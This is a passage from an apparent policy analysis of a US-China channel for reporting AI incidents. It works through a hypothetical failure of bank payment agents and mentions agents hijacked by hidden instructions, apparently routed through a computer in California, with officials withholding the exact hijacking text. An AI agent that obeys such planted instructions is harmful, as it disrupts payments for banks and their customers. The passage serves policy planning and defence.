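The 2024 contacts are useful immediately. Some of the missing payments are in dollars, and the American banks waiting for them might stop sending money to the Chinese banks, assuming they have run out of cash. That could turn a technical fault into a financial crisis. A liaison officer at the PBOC can tell Treasury that the banks are solvent and that their software has failed. Treasury can tell the Federal Reserve, which operates one of the main dollar payment systems and can lend to American banks that are short of cash. The two sides can also agree on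 what to say in public, so that neither starts a rumour about the other's banks.

But the people on the 2024 lists are financial officials, and they next need technical information. The AI channel could carry the name and version of the model, a description of how the agents go wrong, and advice to stop using them for payments. If the PBOC's findings reach Washington at 22:00 on Sunday, American banks have 11 hours to act before their busiest time, compared with two if Chinese officials wait until engineers have found the cause. The warning could also help hospitals or power companies, which may use the same model for other work.

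A warning gives less protection against a hijacking, because an attacker can strike both countries at once. It would still shorten recovery, since engineers in one country could tell those in the other what to look for.

The first weakness is the threshold. At 11:00 four Chinese banks have a backlog that their staff are dealing with, and few officials would call that a national security event. The financial contacts have no published threshold, so an official can use them earlier but is also free not to.

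Embarrassment and secrecy make governments more inclined to withhold warnings. As an invented example, suppose a warning would do 1 unit of harm to the Chinese government by revealing a weakness in its banks. If the fault spread to American banks, it would do 20 more units of harm, 4 of them to China, and a warning would prevent all 20. An official who counts only China's losses will send the warning if the chance of the fault spreading is above 25 per cent. If both countries' losses count, the warning is worth sending above 5 per cent, so between 5 and 25 per cent the official stays silent although a warning would do more good than harm. An agreement to report can close this gap, because each government accepts the harm from sending its own warnings in return for the warnings it will receive.

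The Soviet government faced a similar choice after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. It said nothing to other countries for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents, which now binds both the United States and China. An accident is still embarrassing, but a government that stays silent about one now also violates the convention.

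Officials can also limit what a warning reveals. The exact text that hijacks an agent could be used to attack any bank that had not yet switched off its agents. A first message could therefore name the model and advise banks to stop using it for payments, and the text could follow once they had done so. An American who suspected a trick could download the same model and look for the fault. That check would take time, but a bank that switched off its agents meanwhile as a precaution would only make payments more slowly.

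Doubt about who is responsible is harder to deal with. If the hidden instructions came through a computer in California, some Chinese officials would suspect American intelligence and hesitate to tell Washington what they had found. If they told Washington anyway, American officials might read the message as an accusation. Attackers often route their work through other countries, so the computer's location proves little. It would help to use a format that separated facts from suspicions and limited the first message to effects and protective steps. Even so, a government that believed the other had launched the attack would probably not warn it. The channel works best for malfunctions and for crimes by people whom neither government protects.

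The US Treasury may handle the American side of both channels, since it already does so for the 2024 contact lists and Bessent leads the AI dialogue. One office could then combine the financial and technical messages, which would speed up the response in the payments case. This arrangement would be much less suited to a failure in hospitals. Neither government has published which agency will answer the AI channel at night.

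### How the agreed remit compares with the earlier proposals

The text that both governments published in September is narrower and vaguer than almost any of the agendas that experts drew up in 2024 and 2025. The phrase "risks and benefits" excludes nothing, so officials could discuss every subject on those agendas without a new agreement, but the text doesn't commit them to discussing any of them.

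The incident channel is the more specific of the two commitments. It resembles the "crisis management mechanism" Triolo wanted, but without his red lines. Bessent's plan to compare testing practices is close to the modest exchange MacCarthy and Schonander recommended, and participants in the unofficial dialogue of October 2025 had also asked for compatible testing methods. The exclusion of chip controls from the New York talks matches what Webster and Hass advised in January 2024. Officials did not necessarily take these ideas from the proposals, since a government looking for something easy to agree on could have reached them by itself.

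The spread of dangerous tools to non-state actors has come further in the talks than Sullivan's other subject. Bessent named it as an aim in May, and Xi's phrase about malicious use would include it, but the joint text does not mention it. The September commitments also leave out biological weapons, which most of the earlier agendas included. An incident channel is also not well suited to this danger, which grows as models improve and spread and may never produce a single event to report. Officials could make the channel more useful by defining some warning signs as incidents, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights or the discovery that a model already on the internet gives real help with a pathogen.

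Financial instability does not appear in the published commitments, although the officials in charge of the dialogue know more about it than about any other AI risk. The new channel would not suit the crash that Sullivan described. If that crash were as fast as the flash crash of 2010, a warning passed through two governments would probably arrive after the market had recovered or exchanges had halted trading. A payments failure lasts longer and gives officials time to act, and they could prepare for one without a new agreement. Treasury and the PBOC could update the 2024 contact lists, add people who understand the banks' AI systems, and repeat that autumn's communication exercise with a faulty AI agent causing the failure.
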